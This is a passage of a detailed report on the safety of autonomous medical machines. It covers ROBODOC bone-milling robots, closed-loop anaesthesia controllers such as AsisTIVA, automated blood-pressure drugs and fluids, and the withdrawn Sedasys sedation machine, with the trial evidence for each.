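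Bone movement needs a separate check, because even a robot that is working correctly will cut in the wrong place if the bone slips. In an early patent, Glassman, Hanson and Kazanzides describe a strain gauge that detects when the bone slips relative to a fixed reference point. According to *Advanced surgical tool*, the current robot suspends the operation and raises an alarm if the bone moves, and the surgeon can then register the bone again using two small markers in it.

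None of these checks stops the robot instantly. Kazanzides and colleagues give the furthest a joint can travel after a motor fault as *E* + *V*Δ*T* + *P*, where *E* is the error that triggers a shutdown, *V* is the top speed, Δ*T* is the time between checks and *P* is how far the arm coasts without power. Suppose the shutdown limit is 1 millimetre, the top speed is 50 millimetres a second, the software checks every fiftieth of a second and the arm coasts for 1 millimetre. The cutter could travel 3 millimetres before it stopped. Surgeons can tolerate that in some operations but not in others. ROBODOC's designers made it slow and weak so that staff would have time to press the stop button.

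Some of the protection depends entirely on people. Compressed air drives the cutter, and if the valve stuck open, the cutter could start while the surgeon was changing the bit. The designers settled for an on-screen message telling the surgeon to disconnect the air supply first. With a second valve, one of the two could stick open without anyone noticing, and the robot would again depend on a single valve.

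### The dispute in Germany

The manufacturer could not at first get FDA approval to sell ROBODOC in the United States, so it sold the robot in countries that did not require an FDA export permit, according to FIfF (2008), a German association of computing professionals. An accident hospital in Frankfurt signed a contract in May 1994. According to CISST ERC (2006), about 10,000 patients in Germany had ROBODOC operations between 1994 and 2004, and a competing robot, CASPAR, reached 50 to 100 installations before its maker went out of business.

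*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007) recounts that German newspapers were enthusiastic until patients began to describe serious harm. One case reached the Federal Court of Justice in 2006. The patient had nerve damage affecting her leg and foot. According to ZWP online, her surgeon had warned her of this risk in conventional hip surgery but had not expressly mentioned it for the robotic method.

The textbook *Medical Robotics* attributes the end of ROBODOC's use in Europe to press reports of badly fitted implants. The best trial from the period, *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003), points to a different problem. It randomly assigned 154 patients to the robot or to a surgeon working by hand.

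| Outcome | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the implant's stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

Although the robot positioned the implants better, its patients did worse. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage during the robotic operations caused the extra dislocations. If they are right, the robot did what the plan required, but the operations damaged muscle that the plan did not include.

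The robot group started with 74 patients, but the table leaves out 13 whose operations the surgeons finished by hand after the system failed. This is a weakness in the trial, though it doesn't clearly favour either side. Even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the robot group's dislocation rate would be 15%, about four times the rate for surgery by hand.

More recent results for robot-assisted hip replacements are much better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, includes a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of the robotic group returned to hospital with a dislocation, against 0.39% of the conventional group. These figures cover robot-assisted hip replacements in general, so they don't rule out that ROBODOC caused dislocations, but they suggest that robotic surgery need not cause them.

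### The evidence for US clearance

The FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement in August 2008. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) from Integrated Surgical Systems, the manufacturer at the time, cites tests on cadavers and 20 greyhounds, in which the robot cut more accurately than surgeons did by hand. It also cites two US trials in which patients had equivalent scores on the Harris scale, which rates hip pain and function, whether a robot or a surgeon had prepared the bone.

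Equal Harris scores do not establish equal safety, because Honl's patients also had equal scores after two years despite the large difference in dislocations. The manufacturer's summary gives no dislocation rates for the US trials.

Other evidence also favours the robot but would not show up in hip scores. Rasping the thigh bone by hand can crack it. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* includes one trial in which five patients in the hand-rasping group had such fractures, a statistically significant difference from the robotic group.

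Clearance for knees followed in October 2019, after a trial on 115 patients at six US hospitals. The manufacturer's summary, hosted by Innolitics, lists seven serious complications that together affect about 7.6% of knee replacements. At that rate, about nine of the trial's patients would have had one, but none did, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the trial had no control group, and it excluded people with a severe deformity or earlier open surgery on the same knee. Those exclusions define part of the robot's operating envelope.

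The trial's other main measure was the angle of the leg. Three months after surgery, 15 patients (13%) had a leg more than 3 degrees from the planned angle, a clear improvement on the 32% in earlier studies of conventional surgery. The robot cuts to within a millimetre, but milling is only one of the steps that determine the final angle. In one patient, the surgical team left the two bone markers behind.

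Two randomised trials by Song and colleagues support the claim about accuracy. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (Netravali, Shen and colleagues, 2013), a review partly written by the manufacturer's staff, describes both. In one, 30 patients had a robotic operation on one knee and a conventional operation on the other. Seven of the conventional knees were at least 3 degrees off, and none of the robotic ones were. In the other, with 50 patients in each group, 12 conventional knees and no robotic ones were that far off. The robotic operations took about 25 minutes longer in both trials and caused less bleeding. Patients' knees worked equally well after either operation.

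The robot's greater accuracy has not made knee implants last longer. *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty* reports that Kim and colleagues found no difference in function, loosening, implant survival or complications after at least ten years. A safety case for ROBODOC could therefore reasonably claim that the robot prepares a knee as well as a surgeon does, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that patients end up better off.

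### Operations that the robot did not finish

Surgeons often had to finish ROBODOC operations by hand. They did so in 18% of the hips in Honl's trial and in 5 of the first 100 knees in Frankfurt. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their knee operations and cite a rate of 22% at another hospital, where surgeons often stopped after milling had begun.

A common cause in Singapore was a "workspace error", in which the robot calculated that part of the knee was out of its reach. The robot could not adapt the plan, so the surgeon had to reposition everything or stop using it.

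At Liow's hospital, 3.2% of robotic patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. One patient's shin implant was too far to the outer side, and surgeons corrected it 20 months later. That patient probably accounts for the entire 3.2%, because the hospital's percentages fit a group of 31 patients. The case is still a useful warning, because a surgeon who takes over from the robot has to finish a partly completed operation and may be less prepared for conventional surgery than one who had planned it from the start.

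The 10% failure rate was tolerable because each of these patients had a surgeon beside them who could do the whole operation. In a hospital without such a surgeon, one patient in ten would be left with an open knee and nobody to finish the operation.

### A water jet and a laser

AquaBeam, a water-jet robot that removes prostate tissue to a plan, was the first to get FDA clearance for removing tissue autonomously, according to Shahid and colleagues. It shows that robots can follow a plan when cutting soft tissue as well as bone. The task is easier because AquaBeam clears a region with a known boundary and doesn't have to find a particular tube and close it.

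Laser eye surgery is automated in much the same way. The surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the eye to the laser, a step called docking. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and another reshapes the layer underneath. Gumbs and colleagues point out that both lasers follow a programmed sequence under supervision, and that the surgeon does none of the cutting by hand. The cornea is soft tissue, but docking holds the eye in place, as the pins and frame hold the knee.

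### Whether the same argument works for soft tissue

These machines were comparatively easy to make a safety case for because the tissue stays in place, a surgeon can check the plan before the cut, the machine makes few decisions while cutting, and the patient can usually wait if the machine stops, at least in bone surgery. Gallbladder removal meets some of these conditions some of the time.

Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Kazanzides and colleagues note that images from before surgery can guide a robot only if the anatomy doesn't change much, which is rarely true except of rigid structures. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon inflates the abdomen and pulls the gallbladder upwards, so the duct is no longer where a scan would have shown it. The sewing robot STAR adjusted for moving bowel by taking a new picture after every stitch, so the tissue had to stay still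 only from the last picture to the end of the movement. Clipping a duct might meet that requirement. Peeling the gallbladder off the liver would be harder, because every cut changes the shape of what remains.

A surgeon could not approve the cuts in a gallbladder removal the day before, because the duct and artery are hidden until someone clears the tissue around them. Once both were in view, the robot could mark its intended clips and cuts on the camera image and wait for a surgeon to approve them, much as STAR waited for an operator to choose a plan. This would put a human check just before the irreversible step. The check would not cover the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, where the surgeon discovers the anatomy while cutting.

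The condition about decisions fails most completely. ROBODOC's checks compare measurements with limits and don't require the robot to recognise what it is cutting. It can't tell one kind of tissue from another, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of its way or stop it. Honl's trial suggests how badly that can go even in bone surgery. In a gallbladder removal, nearly everything within reach is soft tissue, and much of the skill is in telling one piece from another. A robot that mistook the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct could cut it without exceeding a force limit or leaving a safety volume, so neither safeguard would help.

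Stopping a robot partway through milling a bone is a partial success, because the operation can usually pause while the surgeon fetches ordinary instruments. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* examined 521 problem reports from the United States. Surgeons switched to manual technique in 13% of these cases and cancelled none. The delays mentioned in the reports averaged 18 minutes. A robot removing a gallbladder could pause that long before placing its first clip, but not after tearing an artery.

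## Machines that control the depth of anaesthesia

A surgical robot can pause only if something keeps the patient asleep and stable while it is stopped. That is the anaesthetist's job, and machines can now do part of it. A closed-loop anaesthesia system measures brain waves, muscle twitches or blood pressure and adjusts the drug doses automatically. In randomised trials, these systems have generally kept the measurements on target at least as well as anaesthetists did, but an anaesthetist was always there to take over.

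### What an anaesthetist controls

Under general anaesthesia, the patient has to be unconscious, and the body must not react to pain with a racing heart and a surge in blood pressure. Keyhole surgery also needs slack muscles, but muscle relaxants stop the patient from breathing, so a ventilator has to take over. Anaesthetic drugs tend to lower blood pressure, so someone has to support the circulation.

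When all the drugs go in through a vein, propofol keeps the patient unconscious, remifentanil (a short-acting opioid) reduces the response to pain, and rocuronium relaxes the muscles. To raise the blood pressure, the anaesthetist gives fluid or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels.

A machine can control only what it can measure. Muscle relaxation is fairly easy to measure, because a monitor can send four small electric pulses to a nerve and count the twitches that follow, a test called train-of-four. Unconsciousness is harder, and the usual measure is the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the signals of electrodes on the forehead. According to *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a BIS of 60 to 69 corresponds to deep sedation, 40 to 59 to general anaesthesia, and anything below 40 to very deep unconsciousness.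 Pain is the hardest to measure, and no monitor for it is in wide use.

### Sensor, error, dose

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a closed-loop device as having a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which for anaesthesia is usually a drug pump. The algorithm subtracts the target from the measurement to get the error, calculates a new dose, checks it against fixed limits, passes it to the pump and repeats the cycle. *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* describes a Chinese propofol pump that updates its brain-wave data every five seconds and targets a bispectral index (BIS) between 55 and 65 while a doctor examines the patient's stomach.

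The main difficulty is delay, because the pump puts propofol into the blood but the drug acts in the brain. *Advanced DOA Regulation with a Whale-Optimized Fractional Order Fuzzy PID Framework* (2025) gives the standard equations. The concentration in the brain, *B*, changes at a rate of *k*(*P* − *B*), where *P* is the concentration in the blood and *k* is a constant. If the BIS starts at 100, its value at brain concentration *B* is 100 × *E*^γ / (*E*^γ + *B*^γ), where *E* is the brain concentration that halves the BIS and γ determines how steeply it falls.

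An invented patient has *k* = 0.2 per minute, *E* = 4 milligrams per litre and γ = 2. The brain concentration is 3 milligrams per litre, so the BIS is 100 × 16/25 = 64. Reaching the target BIS of 50 requires a brain concentration of 4. One controller raises the blood concentration to 4 and waits for the brain concentration to catch up. Another, without waiting, adds 1 milligram per litre to the blood concentration every minute until the BIS drops below 50, then subtracts 1 every minute.

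| Minutes | BIS, patient controller | BIS, hasty controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 59 | 56 |
| 3 | 57 | 50 |
| 4 | 56 | 44 |
| 6 | 54 | 41 |

The faster controller reaches the target in three minutes but then goes well past it, because the blood by then holds far more propofol than the brain needs and the controller can't remove it. The slower controller never overshoots, but the BIS is still 54 after six minutes, which is slow if the surgeon has just made a cut. Real controllers work somewhere between the two, and must do so for patients whose *k*, *E* and γ are not known in advance.

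*Design of Cycles by Impulsive Feedback* (2025) discusses controllers for muscle relaxants that respond to the size of the error, its duration and its rate of change. If poorly tuned, these can do worse than overshoot the target. They can oscillate around it and, at low drug concentrations, even behave chaotically. Switching the pump on and off works well enough for surgery. For propofol and remifentanil together, *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (2026) presents a controller that is mathematically guaranteed to converge on its target, which earlier designs often were not. This guarantee would be useful in a safety case, but it applies only to the equations, which don't account for faults such as a loose electrode.

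### Seventeen trials of automatic dosing

Felippe and colleagues published the largest recent analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2026. It combined 17 trials with 1,898 patients, in which either a BIS-guided machine or a clinician adjusted the drug that kept the patient unconscious. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that the machines kept the BIS within 10 points of its target for 17.6% more of the time than clinicians did. Under machine control, patients spent less time with a BIS below 40 and about the same time above 60. Their breathing tubes came out sooner, and they received no more propofol or vasopressor.

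Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* equates the 17.6% to about 20 extra minutes on target in a two-hour operation, and puts the drop in overly deep anaesthesia at 17.2%. Because the two figures are so close, nearly all the improvement probably came from avoiding anaesthesia that was too deep. Anaesthetists have good reason to err on the deep side, since a patient who is too lightly anaesthetised may wake during surgery while paralysed.

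An earlier review, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, was more cautious. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann searched for trials up to November 2022 and called the technology a research tool whose balance of risk and benefit was uncertain. They covered other drugs as well as anaesthetics, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes.

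### Why time in range is not a patient outcome

These trials use the bispectral index (BIS) both to control the machine and to measure its performance. If the BIS is wrong, the controller can keep it on target while the patient is awake.

The BIS depends partly on muscle activity. When ten fully awake volunteers received muscle relaxants and no anaesthetic, their BIS fell as low as 44. For a controller with a target of 45, that reading would have indicated almost exactly the intended depth of anaesthesia.

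Other drugs can move the BIS in the wrong direction. In *Effect of Ketamine on the Bispectral Index*, a dose of the painkiller ketamine raised the BIS above 60 after about 4 minutes and kept it there until about 45 minutes, although the patients were not necessarily less deeply anaesthetised. An anaesthetist who has just injected ketamine can ignore the rise, but a controller without that information would give more propofol.

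Even when the BIS is accurate, it is unclear how much a difference of a few points matters. In *Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery*, Short, Campbell and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 6,644 older patients to a BIS target of 50 (lighter anaesthesia) or 35 (deeper). Within a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups' actual BIS values were also closer than planned, typically 47 and 39. A smaller trial, *Effect of electroencephalogram guided anaesthesia administration*, compared brain-wave guidance with usual care and found one-year death rates of 9.6% and 10.3%, also not a significant difference.

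The most plausible benefit is less delirium, a state of confusion that often follows surgery in older people. *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders in older patients* cites a trial in which 19% of patients had delirium at a BIS of 50 and 28% at the deeper level of 35. But *The effect of anesthetic depth on postoperative delirium in older adults*, which pooled several trials, found no benefit from lighter anaesthesia. *Making brain monitoring routine* also reports that results for delirium are inconsistent, although it recommends more brain monitoring.

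The evidence supports the claim that the machines hold the BIS closer to its target. This is narrower than Felippe and colleagues' conclusion that the machines have a "superior safety profile" in controlling depth. Earlier removal of the breathing tube is a real outcome for patients, but the average gain was 1.7 minutes. Waking during surgery matters far more, but it is too rare for trials of this size to provide much evidence about it.

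### AsisTIVA, a machine that doses three drugs

Most closed-loop systems control one drug. AsisTIVA, made by the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, controls propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium together. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues tested it in a multicentre trial on 120 patients having abdominal, orthopaedic, gynaecological or urological surgery (*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, 2023).

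The software accounts for differences between patients by learning how each one responds to propofol. From the first drops, before the patient loses consciousness, it pairs every BIS reading with the estimated concentration of the drug in the brain. It fits a curve to these pairs, uses the curve to find the concentration that should give a BIS of 45, and adjusts the pump to reach it.

There is no pain reading to guide the remifentanil dose, so AsisTIVA uses the patient's need for propofol instead. The more remifentanil a patient has, the less propofol it takes to hold the BIS at 45, but this effect shrinks as the remifentanil dose rises. AsisTIVA tracks this relationship and treats the point where it levels off as roughly the highest remifentanil dose worth giving. For rocuronium, it aims for exactly one twitch out of four.

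Anaesthesia was adequate on all three measures for 87.2% of the operating time with AsisTIVA and 65.2% with anaesthetists working by hand. Neither group had a serious complication. The gap probably overstates the benefit to patients. Pain control was nearly perfect in both groups. Nagata and colleagues scored any twitch count other than one as a failure, but they accept that many operations don't need such steady muscle relaxation.

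The researchers state that AsisTIVA cannot replace an anaesthetist, who has to watch it continuously and step in if a monitor or drug line fails. By December 2025, some of them had described using it in ordinary practice.

### A fault that must not stop the pump

A bone-milling robot stops when something goes wrong, but an anaesthetic machine cannot safely do the same, because a patient whose propofol stops will wake up. If the BIS signal is poor, AsisTIVA gradually raises the propofol target, and it never lets the target fall below a minimum that depends on age. One patient in the trial was often too deeply anaesthetised because the target had already reached that minimum. The designers accepted this in order to prevent patients from waking.

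For remifentanil, the safe response can be the opposite, since too much of it slows the heart and lowers the blood pressure. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested software from the University Hospital of Lille on 52 patients having burn surgery. The software estimates the response to pain from small variations in the heartbeat. Its safety rules override its dosing rules, and nothing can bypass them. They stop the pump if the upper (systolic) blood pressure drops below 80 or the pulse below 45.

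When blood pressure is between 80 and 100, the software reduces the flow in proportion to the fall in pressure. A fall from 100 to 90, halfway to the limit, halves the flow. Patients on the automatic system had an unstable pulse or blood pressure 4.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% with manual dosing, and received less remifentanil. A person adjusted the propofol in both groups, and the automatic mode started only when surgery began.

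These rules are easy to read and test, which is a great advantage in a safety case. But the right response to a fault depends on the drug and on what else is happening. Low blood pressure is a reason to stop remifentanil, yet stopping it could make matters worse if the patient is also waking up.

### Automatic fluids and blood-pressure drugs

Two Japanese trials added control of the circulation to automatic dosing of the three anaesthetic drugs. In both, a cuff measured blood pressure every two and a half minutes, and the machine acted when the mean pressure fell below 65 millimetres of mercury, a level linked to complications.

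*Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system* (Nagata, Morinushi and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that gives phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The machine gives one dose, adds half as much again if the pressure stays low, and then starts a continuous infusion. In a trial with 20 patients, mean blood pressure was too low for 8.7% of the time with the machine and 20.6% with anaesthetists. But the trial's rules didn't let anaesthetists give phenylephrine before the pressure had dropped, so they couldn't use it to prevent a fall they expected.

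In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) automated phenylephrine for all 79 patients and fluids for 39 of them. When blood pressure is low, the machine speeds up the drip only if the heart is also pumping less blood per beat than it should, because extra fluid does little good when the vessels have merely relaxed. Blood pressure was adequate 82.0% of the time with automatic fluids and 79.9% with manual fluids, practically the same.

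In 5 of the 39 patients, five doses of phenylephrine failed to restore blood pressure, so control passed from the machine to the anaesthetist, as the protocol required. No patient came to harm. The fallback worked properly, but it was needed in about one patient in eight, even though the trial was limited to fairly healthy people.

| What the machine controlled | Patients | Result, machine against anaesthetist | Some of the people excluded |
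|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium | 120 | Adequate anaesthesia 87% of the time, against 65% | Heart surgery, planned cooling, nerve block or epidural |
| Remifentanil | 52 | Unstable pulse or pressure 4% of the time, against 19% | Irregular heart rhythm, pacemaker, diabetes with damaged blood vessels, very low or high weight |
| Phenylephrine | 20 | Pressure in range 85% of the time, against 72% | Heart surgery, badly weakened heart, recent treatment of the heart's arteries |
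| Fluids | 79 | Pressure high enough 82% of the time, against 80% | Heart surgery, irregular heart rhythm, expected blood loss of a litre or more |

All four trials also excluded pregnant women. A hospital that combined these machines could rely on the evidence only for patients who met every trial's entry criteria, so the combined operating envelope is smaller than any single machine's. An older patient with an irregular heartbeat and gallbladder disease would fall outside it.

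Other trials of automatic vasopressors found larger improvements. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six trials with 215 patients in total. The machines increased the share of time on target by 33.9 percentage points. The results were compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in major complications to more than a tripling, so they provide almost no evidence about whether patients were safer.

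### The airway still needs hands

Once the patient is asleep, somebody has to hold a mask over the face, squeeze air into the lungs and then pass a tube through the vocal cords. AsisTIVA can give the drugs in the right order during this work, but Matsuki and colleagues note that the anaesthetist needs both hands to manage the patient's breathing. A remote anaesthetist could advise on the doses but couldn't hold the mask.

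Robots that place breathing tubes are at a much earlier stage than drug pumps. Harutyunyan, Morse and colleagues (2026), in *A novel AI-guided and motorized videolaryngoscope aiming to democratize endotracheal intubation*, tested a motorised, human-operated instrument on five cadavers. The robot in *Integrating Dynamic Representation and Multi-Priors for Transnasal Intubation via Visual Foundation Model* steers a tube through the nose, but has so far done this only in a model of the body. Fuchs, Raeber and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence‐assisted tracheal intubation in humans*, studied real patients, but their software only gives advice, and an anaesthetist placed every tube without being able to see that advice.

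Intubation is dangerous because the patient's oxygen falls while the tube is in the wrong place, and cadavers and models do not reproduce this. If neither a tube nor a mask works, the last resort is to cut into the windpipe through the neck. *Design and evaluation of a prototype medical device* (Tang, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a robot can use to make such an opening, and reports a test of it on pig skin. The tool is meant for a planned procedure in intensive care, where the team has time to prepare. So for the foreseeable future, an operation without a surgeon would still need someone in the room who can manage an airway.

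### Emergencies and failed sensors

The treatment for low blood pressure depends on its cause, which the phenylephrine machine's designers state it does not diagnose or treat. This matters most in a severe allergic reaction, when blood pressure can collapse and the airways can narrow. The main treatment is adrenaline, which none of these machines gives. Rocuronium can itself cause such a reaction, and a controller that only counts twitches would keep infusing it.

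Software that learns from data has not solved this yet. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026), a study with a co-author from the manufacturer, compared an AI system's advice with what anaesthetists had done in 1,008 past operations. The two agreed 91% of the time that propofol needed adjusting, but only 69% on whether to give more or less. For three of the four drugs that act on the heart and circulation, agreement was between 17% and 30%. The anaesthetists may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the study can't show which choice was better because nobody followed the AI's advice.

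Shenzhen United Scheme Technology's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a trial that is still enrolling, will use a learned controller to manage anaesthesia in patients. Sedasys, an earlier sedation machine that its maker withdrew, was also sold for endoscopy. The trial plans to include 164 people aged 18 to 65, without high blood pressure, diabetes, sleep apnoea or obesity, for procedures lasting less than an hour. Even good results would provide little evidence of how the controller handles an emergency, because the trial selects patients who are unlikely to have one.

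The fluid machine cannot manage heavy bleeding because its pump delivers at most 1.2 litres an hour, and a patient who is bleeding badly can need much more than that, including blood. Matsuki and colleagues describe automatic treatment of severe blood loss as still experimental.

Ordinary equipment faults are more common. Three occurred in their trial, all affecting rocuronium. In one, a blockage stopped the pump. In another, somebody had attached the twitch electrode incorrectly, and the patient moved. In the third, the syringe kept moving but propofol flowed back up the rocuronium line, so the rocuronium never reached the patient. A controller that estimates drug levels from the pump's movement would record that dose as delivered. The same fault in the propofol line could let a patient wake, and the main protection would be a BIS monitor, which has its own weaknesses.

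None of the three patients was harmed, because an anaesthetist was watching. Staying vigilant gets harder as machines improve. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe what an automated system reports without checking it. An anaesthetist who has seen a machine run smoothly many times has little reason to check the electrode on the next patient.

### Bleeding that neither machine recognises

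Suppose a surgical robot and an anaesthetic machine work on the same patient without exchanging data. A clip slips off the gallbladder's artery, and blood collects behind the liver, outside the camera's view. The camera images look normal, so the robot continues operating.

At first, the anaesthetic machine has no sign of bleeding either, because a healthy body keeps its blood pressure up by narrowing the blood vessels and speeding up the heart. When the pressure falls below 65 mmHg, the machine gives phenylephrine, a vasopressor, and the reading may recover. If it does, each machine is within its limits, but the drug has hidden the fall in pressure, which was the best evidence that something is wrong.

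A patient bleeding at 100 millilitres a minute loses a quarter of a litre between two cuff readings. Matsuki's system returns control to a person after five low readings in a row, which span ten minutes. In that time the patient loses another litre, of which the pump can replace 200 millilitres. If one dose of phenylephrine briefly lifts the pressure above 65, the count starts again.

Sharing information between the robot and the anaesthetic machine would shorten this considerably. The robot could report that it had cut an artery four minutes ago. The anaesthetic machine could report that the pulse was rising, the volume of blood pumped per beat was falling, and it had just given a second dose of vasopressor. Each of these can have a harmless explanation, but together they are a good reason for a run-time monitor to halt the operation, turn the camera towards the liver and call for help.

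Routine exchanges between the two machines would also be useful throughout the operation. AsisTIVA raises the remifentanil when the surgeon makes the first cut, so it needs a signal at that moment. Electrical noise from the surgeon's cutting instrument was one of the main causes of AsisTIVA's poor twitch readings, and a robot could signal exactly when the current is on. Before the robot closed its scissors around a duct, the anaesthetic machine could warn it that the muscle relaxant was wearing off. The sewing robot STAR had to detect pauses in breathing from its own images, although a ventilator could have reported them.

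None of the trials described here connected an anaesthetic controller to a surgical robot, and doing so would take more than a data cable. If the patient's blood pressure collapses while the robot is closing a clip on an artery, there is an anaesthetic reason to stop the surgery at once and let the gas out of the abdomen, and a surgical reason to finish the clip first. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can settle this in a few words. Two machines would need a rule in advance, and the right rule depends on how fast the patient is bleeding, which neither machine measures.

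## The Sedasys sedation machine and its withdrawal

In every trial of automatic anaesthesia described so far, an anaesthetist stayed with the patient. Sedasys was an attempt to work without one. It gave propofol to people having a colonoscopy or gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or stomach. A nurse ran the machine on the doctor's orders. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, applied in March 2008 to sell it in the United States. An advisory panel backed it in May 2009, but the FDA rejected it in February 2010. The agency approved it in May 2013, and Ethicon withdrew it in March 2016.

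Patients having these procedures are usually sedated with midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl, both of which a nurse may give. Patients wake faster from propofol, but its US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia and not involved in the procedure to give it. Gastroenterologists petitioned the FDA to remove this restriction, and the agency refused in August 2010, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010). Using propofol therefore usually meant paying for an anaesthetist. *Sedasys for anesthesia* (Sibert, 2013) cites a New York Times estimate that performing colonoscopies without anaesthetists could save $1.1 billion a year.

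### A pump that could only slow down by itself

The doctor chose a dose rate. Sedasys then calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and continued at the chosen rate. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and staff had to wait three minutes between increases.

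*One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) points out that Sedasys could reduce the dose but never raise it. It was therefore a closed-loop system in only one direction.

Sedasys used a hand switch to check how deeply the patient was sedated. Every three to five minutes, a voice and a vibration prompted the patient to squeeze it. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine limited further increases in the dose. Egan explains in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that the test was meant to detect when a patient stops responding to "shout and shake", the point at which moderate sedation becomes deep sedation. For patients who couldn't hear the voice or squeeze the switch, the nurse checked responsiveness and entered the result. The switch measures responsiveness more directly than brain-wave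 monitoring does, but it works only in patients conscious enough to answer.

A clip on the finger measured blood oxygen, and a tube at the nose and mouth supplied oxygen and sampled the breath. The machine would not give propofol without an oxygen supply. If blood oxygen fell, the machine responded in steps.

| Oxygen in the blood | Oxygen supply | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| 96% or more | 2 litres a minute, unless staff set it higher | Continues at the chosen rate |
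| Below 96% | 8 litres a minute | Continues |
| 92% (yellow alarm) | 8 litres a minute | Pauses, then restarts at a lower rate once the alarm clears |
| 88% or less | 12 litres a minute | Still paused |
| 85% (red alarm) | 12 litres a minute | Stops until a clinician restarts it |

Slow breathing also set off the yellow alarm, and apnoea, a pause in breathing, set off the red one. Low blood pressure or an abnormal pulse set off a red alarm too, but in those cases the machine kept giving propofol and the doctor decided what to do.

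The designers made this distinction because low oxygen and apnoea are strongly linked to too much propofol, whereas low blood pressure has other common causes. For example, stretching the bowel can trigger a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and widens the blood vessels. Reducing the sedation might then be the wrong response. The remifentanil software from Lille, by contrast, stops its pump for low blood pressure.

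The safeguards limited the machine far more than the staff. Staff could press a separate button to give an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram for brief discomfort, and the machine blocked it only if less than 90 seconds had passed since the last extra dose. The button worked even during a red alarm, although the machine displayed a warning if the cause was apnoea or low oxygen. Pressing it every 90 seconds would add about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than twice the highest starting rate. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of the propofol.

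Stopping the drug was a reasonable response to trouble because the patients were only lightly sedated and breathing on their own, and propofol wears off within minutes. AsisTIVA's patients are under full general anaesthesia, so the system has to keep giving a minimum dose instead.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon removed the anaesthetist in stages. In two preliminary studies with 96 patients, an anaesthetist first operated the machine, and then a doctor and nurse operated it with an anaesthetist in the room. The company then ran its main trial without an anaesthetist.

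That trial took place at eight US centres in 2007 and randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The trial was not blinded, and it excluded people with sleep apnoea, a body mass index of 35 or more, or a procedure likely to last over 45 minutes.

The main measure was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen fell below 90%. Twenty seconds at 85%, for example, would score 100.

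| Measure | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score, colonoscopy | 18 | 99 |
| Average oxygen score, gastroscopy | 39 | 60 |
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds, gastroscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Apnoea for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Apnoea for over 30 seconds, gastroscopy | 38% | 40% |
| Average minutes to recover, colonoscopy | 2.7 | 6.3 |
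| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

Sedasys clearly did better on the oxygen score in colonoscopy. In gastroscopy, the difference could easily have been due to chance. One patient in the trial, who was in the comparison group, needed a bag and mask to breathe.

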